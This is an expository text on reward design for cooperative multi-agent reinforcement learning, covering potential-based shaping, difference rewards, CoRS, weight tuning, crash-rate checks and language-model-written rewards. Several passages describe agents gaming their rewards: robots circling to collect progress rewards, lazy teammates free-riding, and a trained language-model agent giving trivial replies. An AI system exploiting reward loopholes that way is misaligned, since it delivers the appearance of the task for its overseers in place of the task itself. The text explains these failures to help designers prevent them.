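Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that potentials can change during learning without altering the equilibria, as long as the agent uses the potential each state had when the agent visited it. In Devlin's game, even pairs whose potentials kept changing at random between 0 and 50 learned to match more often than unshaped pairs. Part of the benefit may come from disturbing the agents' early preference for the safe branch, so an improvement after shaping is weak evidence that the designer's hint was good.

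Hints matter more in a larger task. Devlin had two agents collect six flags from seven rooms and then go to an exit, where both received 100 for every flag that either had collected. The shaping potential rose as an agent completed the steps of a plan. When the plans divided the flags between the agents, they consistently learned to collect all six. When each agent's plan was to collect every flag itself, one agent usually went straight to the exit and left the other to collect the flags, which took longer. Both designs did better than no shaping. Devlin then added a competitive reward to get the idle agent to collect flags, and it did, but the pair no longer found all six.

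### Testing the other reward terms

The theorem also shows which of the designer's other terms change the game. A step cost comes close to leaving it alone. If every state has a potential of c/(1 − γ), then

F = γc/(1 − γ) − c/(1 − γ) = −c

which is exactly the step cost. But the potential has to be zero when the episode ends, so on its final step the agent would lose c/(1 − γ) instead of c. At SYLPH's step cost of 0.3 and with γ at 0.99, that is 30. The agent would lose the same discounted total whether it arrived in ten steps or never. This would remove any incentive to crash early, but it would also remove the urgency that the designer added the step cost to create.

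A collision penalty written as potential-based shaping would not deter collisions. Suppose a collision has a potential of −K. A robot that hits another loses γK, then gains K one step later when it pulls clear, and the two cancel after discounting. If the collision ends the episode, its potential must be zero, so there is no penalty. A blocking penalty has the same problem, because the robot would recover its loss when it moved away.

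Collision and blocking penalties therefore have to change the game, as designers intend. In the doorway game, raising K above what a robot loses by waiting stops two selfish robots from both going. Potentials can give agents hints about how to do the task, but designers need ordinary rewards and penalties to define what counts as doing it well.

In *Multi-robot Cooperative Pursuit via Potential Field-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), robots gained 20 for catching an evader and lost 20 for hitting a teammate. They also had a potential of 5, 10 or 15, depending on how close they were to the evader. Zhang and colleagues set the potential to zero beyond 0.8 metres so that a robot would not lose reward while circling round to cut the evader off. Such a loss would cancel out over the whole episode, but a robot that receives it immediately may still avoid the manoeuvre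 early in training.

Potentials could also help with failed joint attempts. Giving a high potential to states in which two hunters stand beside the same prey gives the hunters a reason to gather there, which makes joint catches more likely. It does not directly encourage them to try a catch once they are in position, because a failed attempt and a wait both leave them where they are and so bring the same shaping reward.

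### Difference rewards

Potentials require the designer to know something about good solutions. A difference reward instead requires a way to work out what would have happened without an agent. It equals the team's score minus the score the team would have had without this agent's action:

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, default)

Here G is the team's score, a is the joint action and a₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions. The second term is the counterfactual, which the designer calculates by either removing agent i or replacing its action with a default such as standing still.

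Agent i's action affects only the first term of its difference reward. If switching to another action raises that reward by 6, it also raises the team's score by 6, so an agent can't increase its reward by lowering the team's score.

Suppose three robots can each visit one of two sites. The team scores 10 if at least one robot visits site 1 and 6 if at least one visits site 2, and extra visitors add nothing.

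| Robots at site 1 | Robots at site 2 | Team score | Difference reward at site 1 | Difference reward at site 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 each | – |
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 0 each | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 10 | 0 each |

When all three robots are at site 1, removing any one of them would not change the team's score, so each receives a difference reward of 0. A robot that moves to site 2 receives 6, which is also what the team gains. If each robot received the value of its own site instead, all three would stay at site 1 and receive 10 each. A team reward would give the right incentive but add noise from the other robots' actions. The difference reward subtracts the team's score without the robot from its score with the robot, so any part of the score that the robot does not affect cancels.

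The difference rewards in the second row add up to 6, not 16, so they do not divide the team's score among its members. They also give a spare robot no reward for working, but in this example its work would not help the team anyway. A lazy agent no longer earns a reward for what its teammates achieve.

Difference rewards do not solve the problem of failed joint attempts. Suppose two robots receive a team reward of 10 for lifting a table together, and a team penalty of f if only one tries. A robot that lifts with its partner gets a difference reward of 10 + f, because without it the partner would have failed and the team would have received the penalty. A robot that lifts alone gets −f. Lifting is therefore worthwhile only if the partner joins with a probability above f/(10 + 2f), the same threshold as with an ordinary team penalty.

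#### What the counterfactual costs

A team of n agents needs n counterfactual scores at every step, in addition to the actual score. Calculating them takes little computation when the score is a simple formula, but a lot when the designer has to rerun the simulation with each agent removed in turn. With real robots, a rerun is impossible, so the designer has to estimate the counterfactual scores.

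Difference rewards can also miss harm that takes time to appear. Suppose robot A blocks robot B at step 5, which makes B miss a delivery at step 20. If the designer removes A only at the step being scored, B is already late with or without A, so A's difference reward never reflects the loss. *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2018) proves that difference rewards rank actions in the same order as the team score, but the proof covers only immediate rewards in a given state and assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes. PRIMAL's blocking test accounts for later delays because it compares whole remaining paths.

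### Tests with more than one objective

Mannion and colleagues compared potentials and difference rewards on a simulated beach with five sections. Each of 50 tourists chose once per episode whether to stay or move to a neighbouring section. A section with x tourists scored x·e^(−x/3), which is highest at three tourists, and a second score was higher when the two types of tourist were more evenly mixed. The two scores conflicted, so the aim was to find the Pareto optimal outcomes, in which neither score can rise without the other falling. There were 12 such outcomes with 50 tourists, and 19 in a harder version with 100 tourists and a capacity of five per section.

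The table shows how many of these outcomes agents found with each reward over 50 training runs. "Coverage" compares the area covered by the good compromises found in an average run with the area covered by the full set, on a graph of the two scores.

| Reward | Found, 50 tourists | Coverage | Found, 100 tourists | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 12 of 12 | 99.7% | 16 of 19 | 99.3% |
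| Team reward, potential for the middle section | 10 | 92% | 0 | 85% |
| Team reward, potential for spreading out | 1 | 73% | 0 | 59% |
| Team reward | 0 | 72% | 0 | 64% |
| Own section's score | 0 | 60% | 0 | 58% |
| Random choices | 0 | 70% | 0 | 48% |

The beach's total capacity score is highest, at 4.4, when most of the 50 tourists crowd into one section and three go to each of the others. An even spread of ten per section scores only 1.8. A tourist rewarded with its own section's score does better by leaving a crowded section for a quieter one, which pushes the group towards the even spread. That may be why, with 50 tourists, this reward led to worse results than random choices.

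A difference reward instead encourages tourists to join a crowd. A fourth tourist in a section lowers its score from 1.10 to 1.05 and so receives −0.05, whereas joining a crowd of thirty changes the score by almost nothing. The potential for the middle section had a similar effect, but only because the designers already knew that one section had to be sacrificed. With 100 tourists, the potential for spreading out did worse than the plain team reward. Mannion, Devlin, Mason and colleagues (2017) had proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that potentials leave the set of Pareto optimal outcomes unchanged, but a poor potential can still make those outcomes harder to find.

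The beach task suits difference rewards well because each episode is one step and a tourist affects only the section it is in. Mannion and colleagues also tested a longer task, in which nine agents set the output of electricity generators every hour for a day and a tenth generator covered any shortfall. The aims were to keep fuel costs and emissions low without pushing the tenth generator past its limits. They calculated each agent's counterfactual as if its generator had kept its output from the previous hour, because removing the generator would have been an odd comparison.

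Agents with difference rewards again learned fastest, and they ended with significantly lower costs and emissions than agents with the team reward. They also recovered soonest when a randomly chosen generator failed halfway through training. A potential that favoured low output sped up learning at first but led to higher final costs. None of the learning agents matched an earlier genetic algorithm, whose schedules had 4.2% lower costs and 6.8% lower emissions than those of the agents with difference rewards.

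### Collisions in a robot swarm

In *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better*, Kaminka and Douchan (2025) applied difference rewards to collision avoidance. Their robots search for items and carry them to a collection point, but get in one another's way, especially near that point. The robots cannot communicate, and each learns independently which avoidance method to use when a collision is imminent.

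An earlier reward, the effectiveness index, used only the time between a robot's own collisions and how much of that time it spent on avoidance, which any robot with a clock can measure. But Kaminka and Douchan found that robots often reduced their own avoidance time in ways that hindered others, and the swarm as a whole did worse. Suppose a robot can either push past another in 2 seconds, delaying it by 10, or go round it in 5. Pushing past takes the robot less time, but the pair loses 12 seconds instead of 5. The other robot would have lost no time if the first had been absent, so the difference reward is −12 for pushing past and −5 for going round, which favours going round.

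Kaminka and Douchan show that a swarm collects more items when it spends less total time on avoidance. They derive each robot's reward from its contribution to a swarm-wide version of the effectiveness index. The new reward equals the old one plus a term for how the swarm would have done without that robot. A robot that can measure only time cannot observe this, so the term has to be an estimate. Different assumptions about the absent robot give upper and lower limits for it, and the experiments used several approximations.

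The approach worked in tests with real and simulated robots, and swarms generally did best when their members learned to respond differently from one another to a potential collision. Reddi and Vinnicombe's two agents also specialised, but each pursued its own reward, whereas the swarm's robots learned from a reward for their contribution to the group.

### Crediting an agent for its neighbours' options

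Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, avoided counterfactual absences. Their method, CoRS, credits an agent with the best reward that each neighbour could still obtain after the agent's move:

r̃ᵢ = (1 − α)·rᵢ + α·(1/|Nᵢ|)·Σ max rⱼ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ), summed over the neighbours j in Nᵢ

The maximum is over neighbour j's possible actions aⱼ, and |Nᵢ| is the number of agents within two cells of agent i. The coefficient α plays the same role as the sharing weight w. With ordinary reward sharing, an agent loses reward whenever its neighbour makes a mistake. This formula depends only on the options agent i's move leaves the neighbour, whichever one the neighbour takes. Song and colleagues found that this made training much more stable.

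CoRS is closely related to a difference reward. The designer could subtract the best reward each neighbour could have had if agent i were absent. In a given state, the amount subtracted would be the same for all of agent i's actions, so it would not change which action earned the most at that step.

The credit CoRS gives for a single step is small. An agent loses 0.070 for a step towards its goal and 0.075 for a step away or for waiting anywhere but at the goal. If its move lets one neighbour advance that would otherwise have had to wait, the credit rises by 0.005α, which is less than 0.001 at Song and colleagues' tuned α of 0.1675. For moves like these, CoRS mainly breaks ties between routes that are about equally good for the agent itself. In their illustration, an agent has two equally short routes, and the agent gets more credit for the one that lets its neighbour through.

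#### The theorem and its assumptions

Song and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, agents that each maximise their own CoRS return also maximise the total when α is 1/2.

- Resting on the goal brings a reward of 0, every move or wait elsewhere brings the same negative reward, and a collision brings a worse one.
- Nobody reaches a goal during the interaction.
- All the other agents act as one, cooperating fully and never colliding among themselves.

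The tested system differs from the theorem's setup on all of these points. Moves towards the goal are penalised less than other moves, α is about a third of the theorem's value, and the other agents learn independently. The theorem also uses the best joint action of all the other agents, and ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million joint actions. CoRS instead considers neighbours one at a time, which takes at most 60 checks for the 12 cells within range. The theorem helps to explain the idea, but the evidence that the tested system works must come from the experiments.

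#### The results

Song and colleagues added CoRS to DHC, an existing pathfinding system, and tested DHC with and without it on 200 maps per setting. The table shows the average number of steps on a 40-by-40 grid.

| Agents | DHC | With CoRS | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64.2 | 50.4 | 21% |
| 16 | 86.9 | 68.5 | 21% |
| 64 | 179.7 | 151.0 | 16% |

With 64 agents, the success rate also rose by more than 20%. But routes shortened at least as much with four agents as with 64. If cooperation explained the shorter routes, the reduction should be smallest with four agents, because they rarely meet on a map of that size. On an 80-by-80 grid, the reduction in route length fell from 20% with four agents to 9% with 128. The time limit may hide some of the gain in crowded tests, because it cuts off failed runs before their full length can be measured.

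Another likely reason is that Song and colleagues also raised the reward for moving towards the goal and ran several rounds of extra training while tuning α. Either change could shorten routes even for an agent on its own. To isolate the contribution of CoRS, they would have had to give DHC the new rewards and the same extra training, but with α at zero.

### Language-model teams with a lazy member

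Lazy agents also appear in teams of language models trained with reinforcement learning. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examines ReMA, a system in which a "meta-thinking" agent guides a reasoning agent through a problem. The researchers measured each agent's influence by suppressing the model's attention to what that agent had written and observing the effect.

After training, the reasoning agent contributed much less than the meta-thinking agent. A prompt that discouraged trivial replies narrowed the gap, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than in an untrained team. The team's score rose only from 74.4 to 75.0. The untrained models did not have the same imbalance, so it probably came from training, and an instruction can do little about behaviour that the reward still favours.

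A contribution reward would address the incentive itself, but influence is a poor measure of contribution because an agent can have a lot of it without helping, for example by persuading its teammate of a wrong answer. A difference reward would instead compare how often the team is right with and without the agent's messages. This comparison takes many attempts because language models give varying answers. If a team solves a problem 75% of the time with an agent and 65% without it, measuring that 10-point gap with a standard error of 5 points takes about 166 attempts with the agent and 166 without, for one agent on one problem. A trainer would have to use far fewer attempts per problem and average the noise over many problems.

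*Everyone Contributes!* (2025) changes the reward without removing agents. It treats a team of language models as a public goods game in which agents contribute in turn, and adds a "synergy-aligned reward" to encourage contributions. Its equilibrium depends on this reward and on the assumption that every agent's contribution scores above zero. The paper bases that assumption on language models usually producing something substantial when prompted, and acknowledges that a rational human might contribute nothing. The assumption rules out a silent agent, but one that writes a few nearly useless words could still satisfy it. The ReMA experiments needed a prompt to discourage such replies.

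## How the weights change what is learned

Only the ratios between reward terms determine the best policy, but their absolute size still affects training. Rogalski and Welikala (2026) trained agents to patrol a network so that no important node went unvisited for long, in *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks*. They set the weights on all three reward terms to 0.05 because higher values made training unstable. They judged stability from the shape of the reward curves and gave no figures.

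Larger rewards cause larger updates to the network, which can overshoot. Learning algorithms also often include terms that do not scale with the reward. Sartoretti and colleagues, for example, gave PRIMAL's learner a small bonus for keeping its choice of actions random. If a designer divided every reward by twenty without changing that bonus, the bonus would count for twenty times as much relative to the rewards, and the agents would behave more randomly.

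Reward terms with the same weight can differ in importance. In Rogalski and Welikala's reward, the collision term is −3, while a "momentum" term grows by 1 for every step an agent spends at a node that still needs attention. After 30 such steps in a row, the momentum reward for a single step is ten times as large as the collision penalty, although both terms have a weight of 0.05. To compare the terms' importance, a designer has to work out how much each adds up to over an episode.

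### Why behaviour changes suddenly

Suppose an agent can learn one of two policies for crossing a warehouse. The hurried policy takes 20 steps and causes 0.10 collisions per trip on average, and the careful one takes 26 steps and causes 0.01. With a step cost of c and a collision penalty of K, a hurried trip loses 20c + 0.10K and a careful one loses 26c + 0.01K. These losses are equal when 0.09K = 6c, which means the collision penalty is about 67 times the step cost.

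Raising the exchange rate from 20 steps per collision to 60 therefore changes nothing, but raising it from 60 to 70 cuts collisions to a tenth. If the agent has many policies to choose from, it switches between them in many smaller steps as the rate rises, and the change can look smooth. In Pong, the jump from short rallies to very long ones between two neighbouring reward settings may have been a switch from one policy to another.

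Some policies are not the best choice at any exchange rate. Suppose a third policy takes 23 steps and causes 0.058 collisions. At 67 steps per collision, its total penalty is equivalent to 26.9 steps, compared with 26.7 each for the hurried and careful policies. The hurried policy also beats it at lower exchange rates, and the careful policy beats it at higher ones, so a designer who wants this compromise can't get it by adjusting K.

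### Sharing rewards at the doorway

With several agents, changing the weights also changes how the other agents behave. In the doorway game, a selfish robot goes with probability cd/K in the symmetric equilibrium, where cd is the cost of waiting. Suppose the two robots share rewards with weight w. A robot that goes while the other waits loses w·cd, its share of the other's delay, and the robot that waits loses only (1 − w)cd. If both go or both wait, their losses are equal, so sharing changes nothing.

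If the other robot goes with probability q, a robot's expected losses are

going: Kq + w·cd(1 − q)

waiting: (1 − w)cd·q + cd(1 − q)

These are equal when

q = (1 − w)cd/K

as long as K is greater than (1 − w)cd. If K is smaller, both robots always go. A sharing weight of 1/2 therefore has the same effect on how often the robots go as doubling the collision penalty. The table shows the results for cd = 0.6. The last column adds up both robots' losses.

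| Sharing weight w | Collision penalty K | They collide | One passes | Both wait | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0 | 2 | 9% | 42% | 49% | 1.20 |
| 0 | 20 | 0.09% | 6% | 94% | 1.20 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 36% | 48% | 16% | 0.84 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2% | 26% | 72% | 1.11 |

When K is 0.5, the robots are certain to collide without sharing, but with it, one gets through cleanly almost half the time. When K is 2, sharing makes collisions rarer but increases deadlock from 49% to 72%, because the robots already had good reason to hold back and sharing adds another.

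Sharing still lowers the combined loss slightly at K = 2, because collisions are penalized so heavily. If both robots go with the same probability p, their combined loss is 2Kp² + 2cd(1 − p), which is lowest at p = cd/(2K), the equilibrium at w = 1/2. Raising w above 1/2 increases their combined loss, and as w approaches 1, both robots almost always wait.

Robots that always take their more probable action collide every time if K is below 2(1 − w)cd and wait every time if K is above it. For selfish robots with cd = 0.6, this threshold is 1.2, so raising K from 1.1 to 1.3 would replace certain collision with certain deadlock.

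No combination of K and w gets two robots with the same policy through the doorway cleanly more than half the time. A rule that the robot on the left goes first breaks the tie every time, with a combined loss of only 0.6.

*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of self-driving cars from the same company blocking one another at narrow junctions and in car parks. A fixed priority rule would not always help, because the other car may follow a different rule, or both may claim priority. In the paper's system, each agent keeps both options open and commits to one in response to small differences in how the other begins to move. The method needs no communication, but it covers only two agents and assumes that the other agent will accept one of the workable outcomes.

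### Published weights as exchange rates

Exchange rates let us compare rewards that use different scales. *PRIMAL2* (Damani, Luo and colleagues, 2020) adapts PRIMAL to robots that receive a new goal whenever they reach one. In contrast, two studies focus on driving. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) trains one car to brake and keep its distance, and *SceneFactory* (2026) simulates many cars at once. The penalties in the table come from the papers, and the exchange rates are calculated from them here.

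| System | Collision penalty | Cost per step | One collision equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMAL | 2 | 0.3 moving, 0.5 standing still | 6.7 moves or 4 waits |
| PRIMAL2 | 2 | 0.3 | 6.7 steps |
| CoRS | 0.5 | 0.070 towards the goal, 0.075 otherwise | 7.1 or 6.7 steps |
| Single car | 100 | 1 when almost stationary | 100 idle steps |
| SceneFactory | 6 | 0.05 when almost stationary | 120 idle steps |

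The ratio of collision penalty to step cost varies more widely in other designs. It was 4 for Hao's robot arm and 5,000 in the 2020 navigation system with a step cost of 0.0001. At a ratio of 6.7, an agent does better on average by accepting a collision risk of up to 15% to save one step. That limit falls to 1% at a ratio of 100 and to 0.02% at 5,000.

The agreement between the first three systems is weak evidence that 6.7 is a good ratio of collision penalty to step cost, because PRIMAL2 is a sequel to PRIMAL, and Song and colleagues adapted CoRS's rewards slightly from earlier pathfinding systems. The collision penalty also varies relative to the reward for finishing, from 10% in PRIMAL to 17% in CoRS and 40% in PRIMAL2.

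The exchange rates leave out several other things that affect behaviour, including which actions the agents can take. PRIMAL and PRIMAL2 remove invalid moves during training, so an agent can't choose to move into a wall or an occupied cell. The collision penalty applies only in the remaining cases, such as two agents choosing the same empty cell. Without this restriction, the penalty would also have to discourage the invalid moves.

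The length of a step also matters. A step on a grid is a move to the next cell, while a step in a driving simulator may be a fraction of a second. If a car chose an action ten times a second, a hundred idle steps would last ten seconds. The idle penalty in the single-car study applies only below 0.2 metres per second, so a car moving at 0.3 avoids it, and the rate of 100 to 1 doesn't apply to it.

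A penalty's weight can understate how much reward an agent loses when it is penalised. SceneFactory gives progress along the route a weight of 2 per metre, so a collision penalty of 6 equals only three metres of progress. But a collision also ends that car's run, so a car with 50 metres to go loses another 100 in reward it could have earned for covering them.

### What crash rate would the reward accept?

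In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues extend their ranking test to work out how dangerously a car could drive and still do better than staying parked. With G as the return for each of the test's three outcomes (success, staying parked and a crash halfway), the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

where p is the probability of a successful drive. Rearranging gives the number of successful drives per crash at that point:

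p/(1 − p) = (G(parked) − G(crash))/(G(success) − G(parked))

The distance per crash is the number of successful trips per crash, plus a half for the trip that ends in the crash, multiplied by the length of the route. If success is worth 10, staying parked −5 and crashing −10, driving a 10 km route has a higher expected return than staying parked as long as the car averages more than 8.3 km per crash. To raise that threshold to 100,000 km on the same route, the designer would have to lower the return for a crash to about −150,000.

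Knox and colleagues could calculate these returns for nine published rewards. Seven of them gave a higher return to the drive that ended in a crash than to leaving the car parked. Even the strictest of the nine allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would have. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety doesn't matter.

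Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic crash penalty can stop an agent early in training from driving at all. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value. Both approaches require the designer to decide that value first.

The same check is useful for teams. With SYLPH's weights, a robot that stood still for a full 256-step episode would lose 76.8, about as much as it would lose in 38 collisions. That weighting may be acceptable on a grid, where robots that collide stay where they are, but it would be strange for machines that can break. With several agents, the designer also has to calculate the returns for the whole team, because a robot that stands still may be blocking the others.

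### Ways to set the weights

#### Tuning by hand

Most designers choose some weights, train the agents, watch what they do and adjust the weights. All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that researchers on autonomous driving still pay too little attention to reward design.

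Hand tuning is quick, and it catches gross errors such as a robot driving in circles to collect progress rewards. However, the weights may suit only the algorithm and training time used for tuning. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the trial agents, giving it more time to find loopholes. The algorithm used for tuning also has an advantage when it is compared with others.

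Knox and colleagues see two good reasons to adjust a reward after watching the agents. The designer may learn from the behaviour that the reward measures the wrong thing, for example when a robot is fast and safe but always makes the same partner wait. Or the designer may be adjusting a shaping reward, which exists only to help the agent learn. Lowering the collision penalty because the current algorithm has trouble with it fits neither reason, since it changes the task to suit the learner.

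#### Sweeping through the weights

A designer can train agents at many settings, rather than search for one good setting, and plot the results, for example delay against collisions. The plot shows how much delay each reduction in collisions adds. But the number of runs grows quickly. Five values for each of three exchange rates make 125 combinations, and training five times at each combination takes 625 runs. A sweep can also miss good compromises, like the 23-step policy in the warehouse example, which is not optimal under any weight.

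One network can cover a range of weights if it receives them as input. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, condition simulated cars on randomly drawn weights. When two cars collide, each receives a penalty of C(1 + 0.1v), where v is its speed in metres per second and C is between 0 and 1. The reward for reaching a waypoint is 0.25. At 10 metres per second, the collision penalty therefore ranges from zero to the reward for eight waypoints.

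A collision also ends the car's run if C is at least 0.5, so the total loss from a collision jumps sharply in the middle of the range. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second has 20 waypoints left, worth 5 in total. If it crashes with C at 0.49, it loses 0.98 and can still collect the 5. With C at 0.50, it loses 1 and the remaining 5 as well. Ignoring discounting, the total loss is then about six times as large, so any change in behaviour around that point probably comes from the run ending rather than from the penalty.

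#### Setting a limit on collisions

It may be easier to say how many collisions are acceptable than how many steps each is worth. Constrained learning maximises the task return subject to such a limit. A common method uses a multiplier, λ, which acts as a collision penalty that the program adjusts after each episode:

λ ← λ + η(collisions − limit), but never below 0

where η sets the size of each adjustment. If the agents collide too often, the penalty rises, and if they collide less than the limit allows, it falls.

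Suppose the limit in the warehouse example is 0.03 collisions per trip. The hurried policy causes more than that and the careful one fewer, so λ settles near the point where the two are equally good, and the agent alternates between them. It meets the limit on average by hurrying on about two trips in nine. A designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy could end up with either one.

*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a multiplier, λ, to weight collisions in teams that spread out to cover a set of landmarks. For each pair of agents, a network separately estimates how much an action will add to coverage and how many collisions will follow. The agents choose the actions with the highest total of the coverage estimate plus λ times the collision estimate, which is negative. In the paper's example, one action scores 10 for coverage and −5 for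 collisions, and another scores 9 and −1. The agents prefer the first if λ is below 0.25 and the second if it is above.

Because λ is used only when the agents choose actions, the designer can change it after training. The table shows results for several values of λ. Coverage is the share of landmarks with an agent nearby at the end of an episode, and collisions are the average number of overlapping pairs per step.

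| λ | Coverage, 3 agents | Collisions | Coverage, 10 agents | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6% | 0.0055 | 27.1% | 0.122 |
| 0.2 | 46.2% | 0.0037 | 27.6% | 0.107 |
| 1 | 17.5% | 0.0034 | 21.8% | 0.053 |
| 5 | 3.9% | 0.0017 | 1.9% | 0.020 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 0.0022 | 0.5% | 0.016 |

A weight that suits one team size can be a bad choice for another. With three agents, raising λ to 0.2 removes a third of the collisions and hardly affects coverage, but raising it from 0.2 to 1 removes few further collisions and cuts coverage by more than half. With ten agents, a λ of 1 more than halves the collisions and reduces coverage by only a fifth.

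At a λ of 10 the agents almost stop covering landmarks, and with three agents they collide slightly more than at a λ of 5. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues attribute this to erratic evasive moves that cause new collisions. The collision estimates also overstate future collisions, because they are calculated as if the agents will ignore collisions from the next step onwards, and a large λ multiplies this error.

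The evidence is weaker than the paper's claims suggest. The results are averages over only two training runs. For three agents at moderate values of λ, the text reports coverage of 70–82%, but the table gives 17.5–47.3%. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also say their method beats all the others at every team size. It does so by a wide margin for three agents. For ten agents, however, a standard method with its own multiplier had fewer collisions and slightly higher coverage than their system at a λ of 2, although the standard method's two runs differed greatly.

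The experiments also show little about adjusting λ automatically. The limit during training was zero collisions, so λ could rise after a collion, up to a fixed maximum, but never fall. For the tests, the experimenters set λ by hand. The table is therefore a sweep over λ, though it needs only one trained model.

#### Learning the weights

A second learning process can adjust the weights while the agents train, as CoPO does for reward sharing in traffic. This outer process needs its own fixed goal, because if it adjusted the collision penalty to raise the agents' return, it would set the penalty to zero. If its goal combines delays with collisions, someone still has to decide how many steps of delay a collision is worth.

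#### Rewards written by language models

Language models can write a reward function as code from a description of the task. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that this could replace hand-made rewards for teams, because language expresses a designer's intentions more directly than numbers do. Its example instruction, "The robots should work together efficiently without collisions", does not specify whether the robots should wait ten steps or a thousand to avoid a one-in-a-hundred risk of collision. The language model therefore has to pick a number for this trade-off, and the designer may never look at it.

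*LAMARL* (2025) and *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) also use language models in training cooperative teams. Both cite Eureka, a 2024 system in which a language model writes a reward as code. The language model takes over the designer's trial-and-error tuning, which can overfit just as it does when a designer does it.

*GARDEN* (2026) addresses part of this problem by having a language model design one reward program for a family of related cooperative tasks. The model inspects the environment's code, the training records and the agents' behaviour, and tests draft rewards in short training runs. The researchers then use the finished program unchanged on tasks that were unavailable during its design. With the same number of drafts and trial runs, GARDEN did better than two simpler ways of giving the language model feedback, which scored 84.2% and 79.2%. The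 learning algorithm and the rule for choosing the final reward stay fixed, so the language model can't make its rewards look better by changing the test. The transfer is only to new tasks, and a reward that works with one learning algorithm may still fail with another.

Choosing the best of many candidate rewards also exaggerates how good it is. Suppose 20 rewards all lead to a true success rate of 80%, and each trial measures that rate with a standard error of 5 points. The highest-scoring reward will then appear to succeed about 89% of the time by luck. This also happens when people choose from a sweep or tune by hand, but a language model can produce candidates much faster. Training new agents with the chosen reward and reporting only their results corrects the problem.

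### Comparing policies by outcomes

The two warehouse policies, with a step cost of 0.01, show how returns under different weights can mislead.

| | Steps | Collisions | Return if K = 0.5 | Return if K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hurried** | 20 | 0.10 | −0.250 | −0.300 |
| **Careful** | 26 | 0.01 | −0.265 | −0.270 |

An agent trained with K at 0.5 should learn the hurried policy and get a return of −0.250. One trained with K at 1 should learn the careful policy and get −0.270. The second agent looks worse by return, although it has a tenth of the collisions. Scoring both agents with the same reward doesn't show which is better, because each policy scores higher under the reward it was trained with. A table of steps and collisions lets readers decide for themselves how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid a collision.

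The choice of outcome measures can also favour one design. The pathfinding survey by Wang and colleagues found large differences in how more than 200 papers test their systems. Two common measures are makespan, the time until the last agent arrives, and sum of costs, the total of all agents' travel times. Agents trained on a shared clock, which favours letting the agent with the longer trip go first, tend to look better on makespan. Travel times are misleading if they cover only successful runs, because a system that fails on every difficult map then looks fast.

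Collision counts are also hard to compare between teams of different sizes. In the landmark experiments, raising the number of agents from three to ten at a λ of 1 increased collisions about fifteenfold. The number of pairs of agents also rose fifteenfold, from 3 to 45, so the collision rate per pair stayed at about 0.001. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues take this as a sign that their method scales well. But they had also reduced the agents' radius from 0.08 to about 0.05 to avoid crowding, which makes collisions less likely whatever the agents have learned.

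The return is still worth reporting alongside the outcomes because it helps explain a bad result. Suppose a trained robot hurries and crashes too often. If a careful policy would have earned a higher return under the same reward, the learning algorithm failed to find it, and the designer should change the training. If the hurried policy earns more, the reward favors hurrying, and better training will only make the robot hurry more reliably.
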